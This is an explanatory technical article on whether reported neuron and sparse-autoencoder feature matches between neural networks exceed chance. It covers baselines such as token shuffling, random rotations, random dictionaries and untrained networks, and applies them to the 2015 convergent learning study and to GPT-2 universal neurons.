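# How reported neuron and sparse-autoencoder feature matches between networks compare with chance

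## How units are matched between networks, and what chance alone would give

An open question in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, is whether networks that differ in their random starting point, size or design develop the same internal parts. This is usually called universality. Researchers test it by taking a part of one network, searching a second network for the part that behaves most like it, and reporting how similar the two are. But a layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and the dictionaries of features that researchers extract from such layers have tens of thousands of entries. With that many candidates, the best match looks somewhat similar even when the networks have nothing in common. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore evidence of a real match only if it exceeds what the same search returns when no real correspondence exists.

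### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector x of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A neuron takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write the activation as σ(w·x + b), where w is the neuron's incoming weights, b is the constant, and σ is the function, which leaves large positive sums nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A million tokens of text give each neuron a list of a million activations, and most matching studies use these lists. In image networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image and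 produces one activation per position.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover those directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, lay it out, an encoder first turns the vector x into a much longer list of feature activations, z = f(Ex + b), nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

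x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

Each d is a decoder vector, the direction that a feature adds to the sum when it is active. The number of features m is typically 16 to 64 times the length of x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activation. The penalty makes the activations sparse, meaning that most are zero. Some designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Researchers can compare features by their activations on every token and by their decoder vectors. "Unit" here means the neuron, channel or feature that a study matches.

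### Why unit 17 need not correspond to unit 17

The numbering of units carries no information. A layer's output is a sum of contributions, one per neuron, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. If neurons 17 and 400 trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this formally as permutation symmetry. Which neuron ends up in which role depends on the random weights that training started from.

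The same paper also describes how, with some common activation functions, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network does. A sensible comparison therefore ignores a unit's index and scale. SAE features have no natural order either, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order of their entries.

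### Measuring similarity and choosing partners

Activation correlation is the Pearson correlation between two units' activation lists. It is the average, over all tokens, of the product of the two units' deviations from their own means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the scale of either unit's activations. Both networks must process the same inputs, split into the same tokens, so that the two lists line up.

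Decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors, 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Computing it requires no text, but the two SAEs must read the same layer of the same model, because the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond. Comparisons of features across models therefore mostly use activation correlation.

The simplest way to match units is best match, which uses the similarities between all pairs to assign each unit in network A the most similar unit in network B. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call this semi-matching. Several units in A may share one partner, so the score from A to B can differ from the score from B to A. They also note that a wide network tends to get high similarity scores against any other network. In their small example, two networks whose units are uncorrelated with each other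 both reach a perfect score against a third network twice their size.

A one-to-one matching pairs each unit with a different unit in the other network so that total similarity is as high as possible. Standard algorithms find the best matching efficiently, even though there are very many possible ones. If the networks differ in size, some units of the larger one stay unpaired. No two units share a partner, but a unit with no real counterpart still gets one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that two SAE features may therefore be poor copies of each other even if a matching on encoder weights and a matching on decoder vectors both pair them.

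Many papers then reduce the similarities to a match rate, the share of units whose match passes a threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), for instance, counts a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. The threshold is a convention. Like an average similarity, a match rate needs a baseline, which is the share of units that would pass the same threshold if the units did not correspond.

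### The largest of many chance correlations

Suppose a unit in A is unrelated to all M candidates in B, and a researcher estimates the correlations from n independent inputs. Each estimate scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. From the tail of the normal curve, the probability that one of them exceeds a value r is roughly e^(−nr²/2), so about M·e^(−nr²/2) of the candidates exceed r. That expected number falls to one when

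r ≈ √(2 ln M / n)

and this is the approximate size of the best chance match. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves a sharper form, √(1 − M^(−2/(n−2))), which comes to nearly the same number whenever n is large compared with ln M.

For M = 10,000 candidates, 2 ln M is about 18.4. With 1,000 inputs, the best chance correlation is then about 0.14, while a randomly picked candidate would typically have a correlation of about 0.03. With 100,000 inputs, the best chance correlation falls to about 0.014. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, increasing the candidates to a million would raise the best chance correlation only from 0.14 to 0.17. The formula still gives a rough upper limit when the candidates are not independent, because candidates that resemble one another amount to fewer separate draws,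 which lowers the maximum.

Zhang's result also applies to decoder cosines, with the decoder vector's dimension in place of n, because a correlation is the cosine between two long vectors. Against 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best chance cosine is about 0.16. Using more text doesn't lower this figure, because the dimension is fixed. The figure assumes that directions are spread evenly, which can understate chance similarity. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder vectors that crowd into those directions lie closer together by chance. Korznikov and colleagues therefore draw random directions in two ways, either evenly or from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. Evenly spread directions would almost never reach a cut-off of 0.7, so comparing a match rate with them is a weak test.

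### How text breaks the formula's conditions

The formula assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. A passage can discuss contract law for hundreds of tokens, and a unit that responds to legal language stays active with it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this persistence in language models and found that it grows with depth in both raw activations and SAE features.

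Statisticians handle such data by replacing n with a smaller effective number. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) covers brain-scan series. In its simplest case, two series are unrelated, the correlation between successive steps is a in one and b in the other, and the effective number is n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab). If a and b are both 0.9, 100,000 tokens count as about 10,500 independent ones, and the best chance correlation among 10,000 candidates rises from 0.014 to 0.042. Convolutional channels have the same problem because neighbouring positions in an image are correlated.

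The other condition is that activations have no heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme values do not dominate the sums. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) proves that a closely related law, about the largest correlation among all pairs of variables, holds if and only if the tails are thin enough. SAE features fit this condition badly because they are zero on most tokens by design, and *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes most of them as rarely used and a minority as heavily used.

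The formula can greatly underestimate the best chance match when features are rarely active. For example, if features are each active on 5 of 100,000 tokens, scattered at random and always with the same strength, two that share a single token have a correlation of about 0.2. The probability of this is about 1 in 4,000 for a given pair, but a search through 10,000 candidates should find two or three such pairs. The best chance match is therefore about 0.2, while the formula predicts 0.014. If features are active on only one token each, two that share it have a correlation of 1, and a search through 10,000 candidates finds such a match about a tenth of the time. Studies can exclude rare features or use far more text, but it is safer to measure the chance level on the data themselves.

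### Token shuffling and held-out data

To get a chance baseline, or null, researchers remove a specified kind of correspondence between the networks and repeat the matching. The token-shuffle null keeps every unit's activations but breaks the pairing of inputs, so network A's response to one token is compared with network B's response to another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) develops this approach for comparing whole layers and uses the gap between observed and shuffled scores to compute a calibrated score. Its central requirement, that the null take the same maximum as the reported score, also applies to single units. The average correlation of random pairs is too low a baseline for a best match, because the highest of many chance correlations exceeds their average.

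A shuffled baseline accounts for the possibility that a match is only the luckiest of many unrelated candidates, while keeping the units' real, skewed activation distributions. But shuffling tokens one by one also destroys the persistence of activations across neighboring tokens, which makes the chance level too low. Gröger and colleagues note that clustered samples call for restricted permutations that preserve the dependence between samples. For text, that could mean exchanging whole documents.

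de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, avoid the luck of the draw by another route. They choose each unit's partner on one part of the data and compute the correlation on the rest. A partner that won through noise loses its advantage on fresh data, provided that the two parts really are separate; splitting a passage down the middle would let its topic leak from one to the other.

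Neither held-out text nor a token-shuffle null rules out matches caused by the text itself. When two networks read the same text, their units can rise and fall together even if the networks have learned nothing in common. This could happen in two networks with random weights if each unit gave every word in the vocabulary its own arbitrary response. Over a long text, the correlation between two such units depends mostly on the few words that make up much of the text, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of common words than to the number of tokens. If the squared word frequencies add up to 0.01, the effective sample size is about 100, however long the text, and the best of 10,000 candidates reaches a correlation of about 0.4. The match would also hold on held-out text from the same source, because the same words are common there, while a token-shuffle null would put the chance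 level near zero.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) also reports that, for whole-layer measures, similarity among the inputs can produce spuriously high scores even between two random networks. Whether a match is above chance therefore depends on the baseline. A correlation of 0.3 can be far above a token-shuffle null but below what two untrained networks would show.

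### Random rotations and random dictionaries

The random-rotation null keeps the inputs paired and changes the units. Gurnee and colleagues multiply a layer's activations by a random matrix, so that each new "neuron" is a random mixture of all the old ones, and then search the mixtures for the best match. They call the difference between a neuron's best correlation and this baseline its excess correlation. De Varda and colleagues use exact rotations, which preserve every distance between inputs, so the rotated layer holds the same information, including everything that comes from the shared text.

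If the original neurons match no better than the mixtures, any set of axes through the layer would have matched as well. A higher score for the original neurons rules that explanation out. If the two scores are equal, the networks may still share a great deal that is not lined up with individual neurons.

Comparing single neurons with mixtures of neurons doesn't rule out reasons for single neurons to match better other than having learned the same thing. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, whether or not the network has been trained. Mixing also changes the shape of the activation distribution. A sum over thousands of neurons looks more like a bell curve and loses the rare, large spikes of the individual neurons. This difference in shape can account for part of two spiky neurons' margin over the mixtures.

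For SAE features, a random-dictionary null tests whether the trained dictionary matters by replacing it with random directions or with an SAE whose weights are random. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the real one, keeping only the strongest activations on each token. This controls for the possibility that any large pool of sparse units would supply good matches. For judging SAEs in general, Korznikov and colleagues propose a more demanding baseline that fixes the decoder vectors at random values and trains everything else.

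Comparison with a random dictionary cannot separate what the model learned from what SAE training finds in almost any activations derived from text. Words are already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions, so an SAE trained on a model that does little more than pass words along can produce a feature for a frequent word. A second SAE trained on another such model can produce a feature for the same word, and the two would match much more closely than features from a random dictionary would.

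### Untrained networks

The untrained-network control addresses that case by matching against a network with the same design and inputs but random weights. For SAE features, the researcher trains a fresh SAE on the random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built several versions of such a network to test how SAEs are evaluated. One uses the model's weights from before training. Another draws new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because training changes the scale of the weights, which affects how the layers behave. A third does the same but keeps the trained word vectors, so a baseline built on it also includes whatever the model learned about single words. The SAEs they trained on random networks tended to find features tied to one word or a few, and this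 control is meant to catch matches between such features.

Shared inputs and architecture alone cannot explain a match that clearly exceeds the control. Learning could explain it, but the networks could have learned several different things that would produce such a match. For example, both may have picked up the same frequent phrases from the same training text without using them in the same way.

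As a control, researchers can pair a trained network with an untrained one, or two untrained networks with each other, and the results may differ. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) did both and found that untrained vision networks shared structure with one another far above chance, though this structure was very different from that in trained networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, by a whole-layer measure. Training can replace one kind of similarity with another, so subtracting the control score from the trained score doesn't show how much similarity training produced.

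### Skylines

A skyline indicates how high a score could reasonably be expected to go, whereas nulls show how low it could be. Researchers obtain a skyline by running the same matching on a pair that differs in fewer respects. Wang and colleagues use two in their comparison of different architectures. In one, the two models share an architecture and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In the other, both SAEs are trained on the same model, and only the SAE training differs. If two SAEs on one model agree imperfectly, a comparison across models will include that disagreement too, and it should not be attributed to differences between the models. De Varda and colleagues use a different upper reference for neurons, searching for the rotation of a layer that gives the best possible match.

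Some units can score above the skyline in a comparison with a larger pool of candidates. Shared inputs raise both the skyline and the score below it, so a small gap between the two does not show that the networks learned the same thing. The SAE skyline is also less reliable when both SAEs start from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder vectors often stay close to where they started, so a high decoder cosine may reflect little more than the shared starting point. Using different starting weights for the two SAEs avoids this problem.

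## Convolutional image networks: the 2015 convergent learning study

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random seeds and looked for each unit's counterpart in another network. The design closely followed AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. The team trained all four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. The convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, so a search for a partner covers far fewer candidates than in a language model.

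Li and colleagues ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the networks. They correlated every channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another, across every position in every image. They then paired the channels in two ways, by best match and by one-to-one matching.

### Which channels found a partner

In conv1, the best-match correlations range from near 0.3 to near 1. For most channels, the two methods choose the same partner. Where they differ, the one-to-one partner is often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network used six filters for human faces and the other used five, because the sixth filter would have to be matched with one almost unrelated to it.

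Matches get weaker with depth through conv4, then partly recover in conv5. The share of channels with no match above 0.5 is 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. Li and colleagues plot each layer's average correlation but don't give the values. The average is highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4. They also describe conv5 as one of the two best-matched layers, which seems inconsistent with their 75% figure, since conv2 and conv3 both have smaller shares of unmatched channels.

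They concluded that the networks share a core of features, while some rarer features appear in only one network. Because correlation captures only linear relationships, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one channel's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, even when the relationship is nonlinear. They estimated it from 60,000 sampled activations, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same. This is good evidence that the choice of similarity measure matters little. It doesn't show whether the matches are better than chance, because the highest of many mutual-information scores is inflated in the same way as the highest of many correlations.

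### Sampling noise and shared images

Neither the main text nor the supplement reports a chance baseline. Li and colleagues computed correlations between channels of the same network, but they used them to describe the layers and group similar channels, not to judge the matches between networks.

The simplest baseline uses the formula for chance maxima, √(2 ln M / n). Positions within an image are correlated, so it is cautious to count each image as one observation, giving n = 50,000. The largest chance correlation is then about 0.014 among 96 unrelated channels and 0.015 among 384. Even the weakest conv1 matches are about twenty times higher. Activations with heavy tails would raise the chance level, but it would reach 0.3 only if the 50,000 images were equivalent to about 100 independent observations, so sampling noise cannot explain these matches.

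The photographs themselves might produce correlations between unrelated filters. A clear sky leaves almost every edge filter inactive, while foliage activates many of them at once, whatever their orientation. The activations of two filters that detect different things therefore still rise and fall together with local contrast. Suppose each channel's activation is the local contrast multiplied by a factor of its own, and that the contrast and the two factors are independent, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. The correlation between the two channels is then exactly 1/3, and more images would not reduce it. Shared contrast alone could therefore produce a conv1 match of 0.3.

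Contrast does not adequately explain correlations near 1, since the two filters must respond to nearly the same pattern. But a conv1 filter covers only a small patch of the image, and a few coarse patterns account for much of the variation among patches of natural photographs. Closely matching pairs may therefore be fairly common among any filters suited to such images.

Two of the controls described earlier would help separate these possibilities. Untrained networks, whose filters are random, would test for the effect of the images and the architecture, and random rotation would test whether the match is specific to individual channels. A third comparison, within-network matching, finds each channel's most similar neighbour in its own network, which shows how alike two different channels can be. If a channel's partner in another network is closer than this neighbour, the partner is a specific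 counterpart. This test is strict because networks contain near-duplicate channels. Li and colleagues found four channels in one network and three in another that all responded to green objects.

The 2015 study already had the correlations needed for the within-network test. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) compares matched channels with channels that share an index, which is a much weaker test because the index is arbitrary.

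### Rotation tests on later networks

Li and colleagues list among their main findings that networks share small subspaces but not the particular axes within them. They did not run a rotation test, and later rotation tests suggest a more mixed answer.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that after a random rotation of the 256 conv5 channels in a single AlexNet, significantly fewer of them detected a recognisable concept. The original axes are therefore special within that network, but this doesn't show that a second network would learn the same ones.

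Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's layer from its original axes to random ones and matching it to a second network at each step. Their soft matching method lets a unit divide its weight among several partners, so that layers of different sizes can be compared. When the sizes are equal, it reduces to one-to-one matching. The matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, whether the networks differed in seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs).

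The most useful figures for judging the 2015 result come from Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla's *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025). They trained pairs of ImageNet networks from different seeds, matched the channels one-to-one and repeated the matching after a random rotation. They used one position per image and five-fold cross-validation. The table gives each network's lowest and highest scores across its convolutional layers.

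| Network | Original channels | After random rotation | Margin of original over rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The original channels matched better than the rotated ones in every layer of these networks, so part of the correspondence belongs to individual channels. But the rotated channels, which are random mixtures of the originals, still scored between 0.14 and 0.74 depending on the layer, compared with a sampling-noise baseline of around 0.015 for a layer of this kind. A correlation of 0.5, the cut-off that Li and colleagues used, can therefore be well above the rotation baseline in one layer and below it in another. On CIFAR-100, the original channels had smaller margins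 over the rotated ones, from −3% to 64%.

Kapoor and colleagues also found no significant difference between original and rotated axes in vision transformers, at the position that collects information about the whole image. They attribute the contrast with convolutional networks to the ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero in those networks. A rotation that keeps all non-negative activations non-negative can only reorder the channels, so the ReLU prevents a layer from using arbitrary axes. This explains why a layer has preferred axes, but two networks could still have different ones, and the ReLU could have this effect without any training.

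### Untrained networks give conflicting answers

Kapoor and colleagues matched untrained networks on their original axes and found consistently lower scores than for trained ones. They give figures for the Procrustes score, which is calculated after rotating one layer to best fit the other and so ignores individual channels. Training multiplied this score by about 2.5 in the first half of the network and by about 6 in the second half. In the very first layers, similarity changed little and sometimes fell, which matters for the 2015 study because its best matches were in conv1.

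In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found the opposite for one-to-one matching. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at widths up to 32 times the standard and averaged the matched correlation over all layers. At every width but the narrowest, two random networks matched better than two trained ones. Widening the networks barely changed the score for trained pairs.

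Layer width could explain part of the disagreement. The units of an untrained layer are all random draws from the same distribution, and a wide layer contains so many draws that most units have a close match in another wide layer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, give much the same explanation for the similarity they saw between two untrained networks. The experiments also use different images and summarise layers differently, so width may not be the whole reason.

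Shared images can strongly affect whole-layer comparisons of first layers. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, two networks scrambled with random noise scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of whether they treat the same images as similar, while a trained network and a fine-tuned copy scored 0.95. After a correction for similarity among the images themselves, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The example used only 20 images and didn't match individual channels, but it suggests that a high raw score in conv1 is weak evidence of shared learning.

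Brown and colleagues rotated a trained layer, froze it and retrained everything after it, but the later layers could not undo the rotation. When they rotated successive layers this way, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had never been trained. So a network depends on its own axes even if another network, trained in the same way, ends up with different ones. Copying the first two blocks of one network into another before training made the later layers match significantly better, which suggests that the axes of deeper layers depend partly on arbitrary choices near the input.

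Researchers disagree about why trained networks would share axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a hard enough task forces networks to agree down to single units. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all alignment appears within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaks, and they attribute it more to the images and the architecture than to the final solution to the task. However, they tracked alignment over training with the Procrustes score, which ignores axes, so it is still an open question when single channels come to agree.

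### Matching groups of neurons by the subspace they span

Wang, Hu and colleagues replaced single partners with groups. A later layer receives weighted sums of a layer's activations, so two groups of neurons supply the same information if every weighted sum available from one is also available from the other. The set of all such sums is the group's span. Write each neuron's activations over the inputs as one long vector z. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form an ε-approximate match if

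- every neuron x in X lies within ε·|z_x| of the span of Y, and
- every neuron y in Y lies within ε·|z_y| of the span of X.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, the maximum match. The similarity score is the share of all neurons in the two layers that belong to the maximum match. A simple match is a non-empty match that is not a combination of smaller ones. If two networks shared features neuron by neuron, there would be many simple matches with one neuron on each side.

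The algorithm for finding the maximum match starts with both full layers and removes any neuron that the other layer cannot reproduce within ε. Each removal shrinks the span available for reproducing the other layer's neurons, so the algorithm rechecks the remaining neurons until no more need to be removed.

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each experiment, using VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and averaged the scores over all pairs. The CIFAR-10 networks were between 91% and 95% accurate. The scores, plotted for several values of ε, were very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. They were higher near the input and sometimes near the output. The researchers attribute the similarity near the output to both networks giving mostly correct answers. This similarity was absent in a less accurate ImageNet network.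 Small simple matches were rare even in layers with high scores.

Chance cannot explain scores this low, because it raises scores by letting a large enough group of neurons partly reproduce any activation pattern. The span of N unrelated neurons captures about N/n of the squared length of a random vector over n inputs. With 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this is about 5%, so an unrelated neuron would count as a match only if ε were about 0.97 or more.

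### Why the two results are compatible

A subspace match requires a correlation well above 0.5. Ignoring the effect of subtracting means, two single neurons match if their correlation is at least √(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.3 that threshold is 0.95, and a pair correlated at 0.5 would match only if ε were at least 0.87. Many conv1 pairs that Li and colleagues regard as matched would therefore fail, as would nearly all pairs in conv4.

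Li and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a subspace match. They predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed the weights towards zero. Under the heaviest penalty, the error was about 0.5 in every layer, roughly what a prediction would get without any information from the other network. Across the penalties they tabulated, the lowest error was 0.162 in conv1, 0.423 in conv4 and 0.436 in conv5. These errors leave about a third of the variation unexplained in conv1 and more than 80% in conv4 and conv5. For a subspace match, a typical conv1 channel would need an ε of about 0.6, and a typical conv4 or conv5 channel would need an ε above 0.9. By this measure, too, the 2015 networks had little in common beyond their early layers, although Li and colleagues caution that poor training of the prediction layer could explain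 some of the error.

In the early layers, a few channels from one network were enough to predict most of what could be predicted about a channel in the other. In conv1, an average of 4.7 channels per target gave an error of 0.235, and in conv2, an average of 2.5 channels did nearly as well as the full set. These small groups count as shared if partial prediction is enough, but not if each group must reproduce the other almost completely.

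Wang, Hu and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different things or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. A 2019 reply, *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, takes the second view. Subspace matching is biased towards low scores when ε is small, because a neuron that the other network reproduces to 80% then counts the same as one it cannot reproduce at all. The best-match correlation is biased towards high scores, because it gives credit for any partial resemblance, including resemblance produced by the photographs alone.

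## Neurons shared by GPT-2 models trained from different seeds

Gurnee and colleagues asked the 2015 image study's question about language models and added the baseline that study lacked. They measured how closely neurons in GPT-2 match neurons in a copy trained from a different random seed, then subtracted how closely they match random mixtures of that copy's neurons. They varied only the seed because they considered it the smallest possible change to a network. Neurons that don't reappear when only the seed changes are unlikely to reappear in a network of a different size or design.

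Scoring a neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network was already an established method in language processing. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used it to rank the neurons of translation and language models, on the hypothesis that neurons found in several models matter most for the task. Counting shared neurons, unlike ranking them, requires a cut-off, and the count depends on both that cut-off and the baseline.

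### From best correlation to excess correlation

The main experiment used five GPT2-medium models, labelled a to e. Each has 98,304 neurons, with 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, in passages of up to 512 tokens. They left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each passage.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" correlates the activations of every neuron in network a with those of every neuron in network b, in any layer, and keeps the highest correlation for each neuron in a. It then compares a with networks c, d and e in the same way. Each pair of networks requires almost 10 billion correlations, so the paper computes them from running totals instead of storing the activations.

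For the baseline, they repeated the search among random mixtures of each layer's neurons, using a square matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so that there were as many mixtures as neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is

excess(i) = average over networks b to e of [ highest ρ(i, neuron) − highest ρ(i, mixture) ]

where ρ is the activation correlation. For example, a neuron with best matches of 0.80, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.79 and a baseline of 0.20 in every network has an excess of 0.59. The random matrix is only approximately a rotation, because its mixtures are not exactly perpendicular. This should barely affect the baseline, since each mixture on its own is still a random direction through the layer.

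### What passed the 0.5 threshold

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. They repeated the experiment on GPT2-small and on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another open family.

| Model | Neurons | Share with excess above 0.5 | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
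| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

The paper reports the GPT2-medium share as 1.23%, but its count of 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons gives 1.27%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

Gurnee and colleagues plot the distributions of the raw, baseline and excess correlations but do not give averages in the text. Each distribution is almost identical for GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M but differs for GPT2-small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models also differ in training text and in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

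GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, which could raise its count of universal neurons. Under best match, several neurons can share one partner, so a function that a network implements five times can add five neurons to the count. Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent duplicates among the universal neurons, though few were exact copies in their weights. The 1,253 neurons therefore probably represent fewer than 1,253 distinct shared functions.

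A neuron's best correlation varied little across the four networks. The gap between its highest and lowest value averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. This consistency is limited evidence of real matches, because the highest of 98,304 chance correlations would also be about the same in every network. The depth of the matches is more informative. The search covered all 24 layers, so a partner picked by chance would be in the same layer only about 4% of the time, yet best matches tended to lie at similar depths. Chance would not produce that pattern, even in a large search, but the shared text could if early layers in every network still closely reflect the individual words.

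### From almost every neuron to 1 in 80

The share of neurons that count as matched depends heavily on what the matches are compared with. Under an idealised token-shuffle null, with independent tokens and no heavy tails, the best chance correlation among 98,304 candidates is

√(2 ln 98,304 / 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0005

Real text breaks both conditions, but even if this reduced the effective number of tokens a thousandfold, the figure would rise only to about 0.015. Almost every neuron would pass a test with that threshold, because processing the same 100 million tokens is enough to make neurons in two networks correlate far more strongly. About 1 neuron in 80 passes when the test instead requires a margin of 0.5 over the rotation baseline.

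This drop comes both from replacing the shuffled tokens with random mixtures, which raises the baseline, and from requiring a neuron to beat that baseline by 0.5. A neuron with a best match of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2 is well above the baseline but doesn't count as universal. The 1.27% figure is therefore the share of neurons that beat the random-mixture baseline by 0.5, not the share that match better than chance.

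Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. In the journal version, published in June 2024, they added a plot of how the number of universal neurons changes with the threshold. They had stated in the preprint that 1–5% of neurons are universal and presented this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. In the journal version, they state only that 1–5% pass "a certain threshold of universality" and omit the inference about the unit of analysis.

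The margin can exclude shared neurons as well as weak matches. No correlation exceeds 1, so a neuron whose baseline averages 0.5 or more cannot pass, even if every other network contains an exact copy of it.

### What the random mixtures test

A short calculation shows what determines the baseline. Suppose a neuron in network a has correlation ρⱼ with neuron j in some layer of network b, and that neuron j's activations have standard deviation σⱼ. If no small group of neurons dominates the layer, the neuron's correlations with random mixtures of that layer scatter around zero with a standard deviation s, where

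s² = (σ₁²ρ₁² + σ₂²ρ₂² + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

s is a typical correlation between the neuron and the neurons of that layer, with more weight on those that vary more. The highest of several thousand such draws is roughly four times s, so a typical correlation of 0.02 gives a baseline of about 0.08, and 0.1 gives about 0.4. Anything that makes a neuron mildly correlated with a whole layer, including the shared text, raises its baseline.

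Two extreme cases show what the comparison can detect. In both, a layer has 4,096 mutually uncorrelated neurons with equal variance.

- **An exact copy of the layer.** Each neuron has a partner with a correlation of 1. The typical correlation s is 1/64, so the baseline is about 0.06 and the excess about 0.94.
- **A rotated copy of the layer.** The second network holds exactly the same information, but each of its neurons is a mixture of the first network's neurons. The best single match is now about 0.06. Mixing the neurons again gives about 0.06 as well, so the excess is close to zero.

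If the second network were a rotated copy of the first, each neuron in the first would exactly equal a weighted sum of neurons in the second, but none would count as universal. So the 98.7% of GPT2-medium's neurons that did not count as universal do not necessarily carry information specific to one seed.

The random mixtures are also chosen without reference to the neuron being matched, and a few thousand of them cover very little of a space with 4,096 dimensions. A mixture chosen to fit the neuron would always match it at least as well as the best single neuron in the layer, since a single neuron is a mixture with all the other weights at zero. De Varda and colleagues' search for the best possible rotation, described earlier, therefore addresses a different question. Robinson (2025), which studies how well artificial neurons predict brain activity, uses random rotation much as Gurnee and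 colleagues do. The rotation shows how far that predictive power could be concentrated in a few neurons by chance.

Excess correlation is not directly comparable to the raw neuron correlations that other studies report, such as those between two one-layer transformers or between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures. A raw correlation of 0.6 could correspond to an excess of 0.5 in one layer and 0.1 in another.

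### Rarely active neurons and bell-shaped mixtures

The mixtures described earlier have bell-shaped activations and lack the rare, large spikes of some single neurons. Most universal neurons have such spikes. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have a large negative constant b, which keeps them inactive most of the time. Before the nonlinear function, their values are strongly skewed and have high kurtosis, so rare extreme values account for much of the variation. The other neurons typically have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a bell curve.

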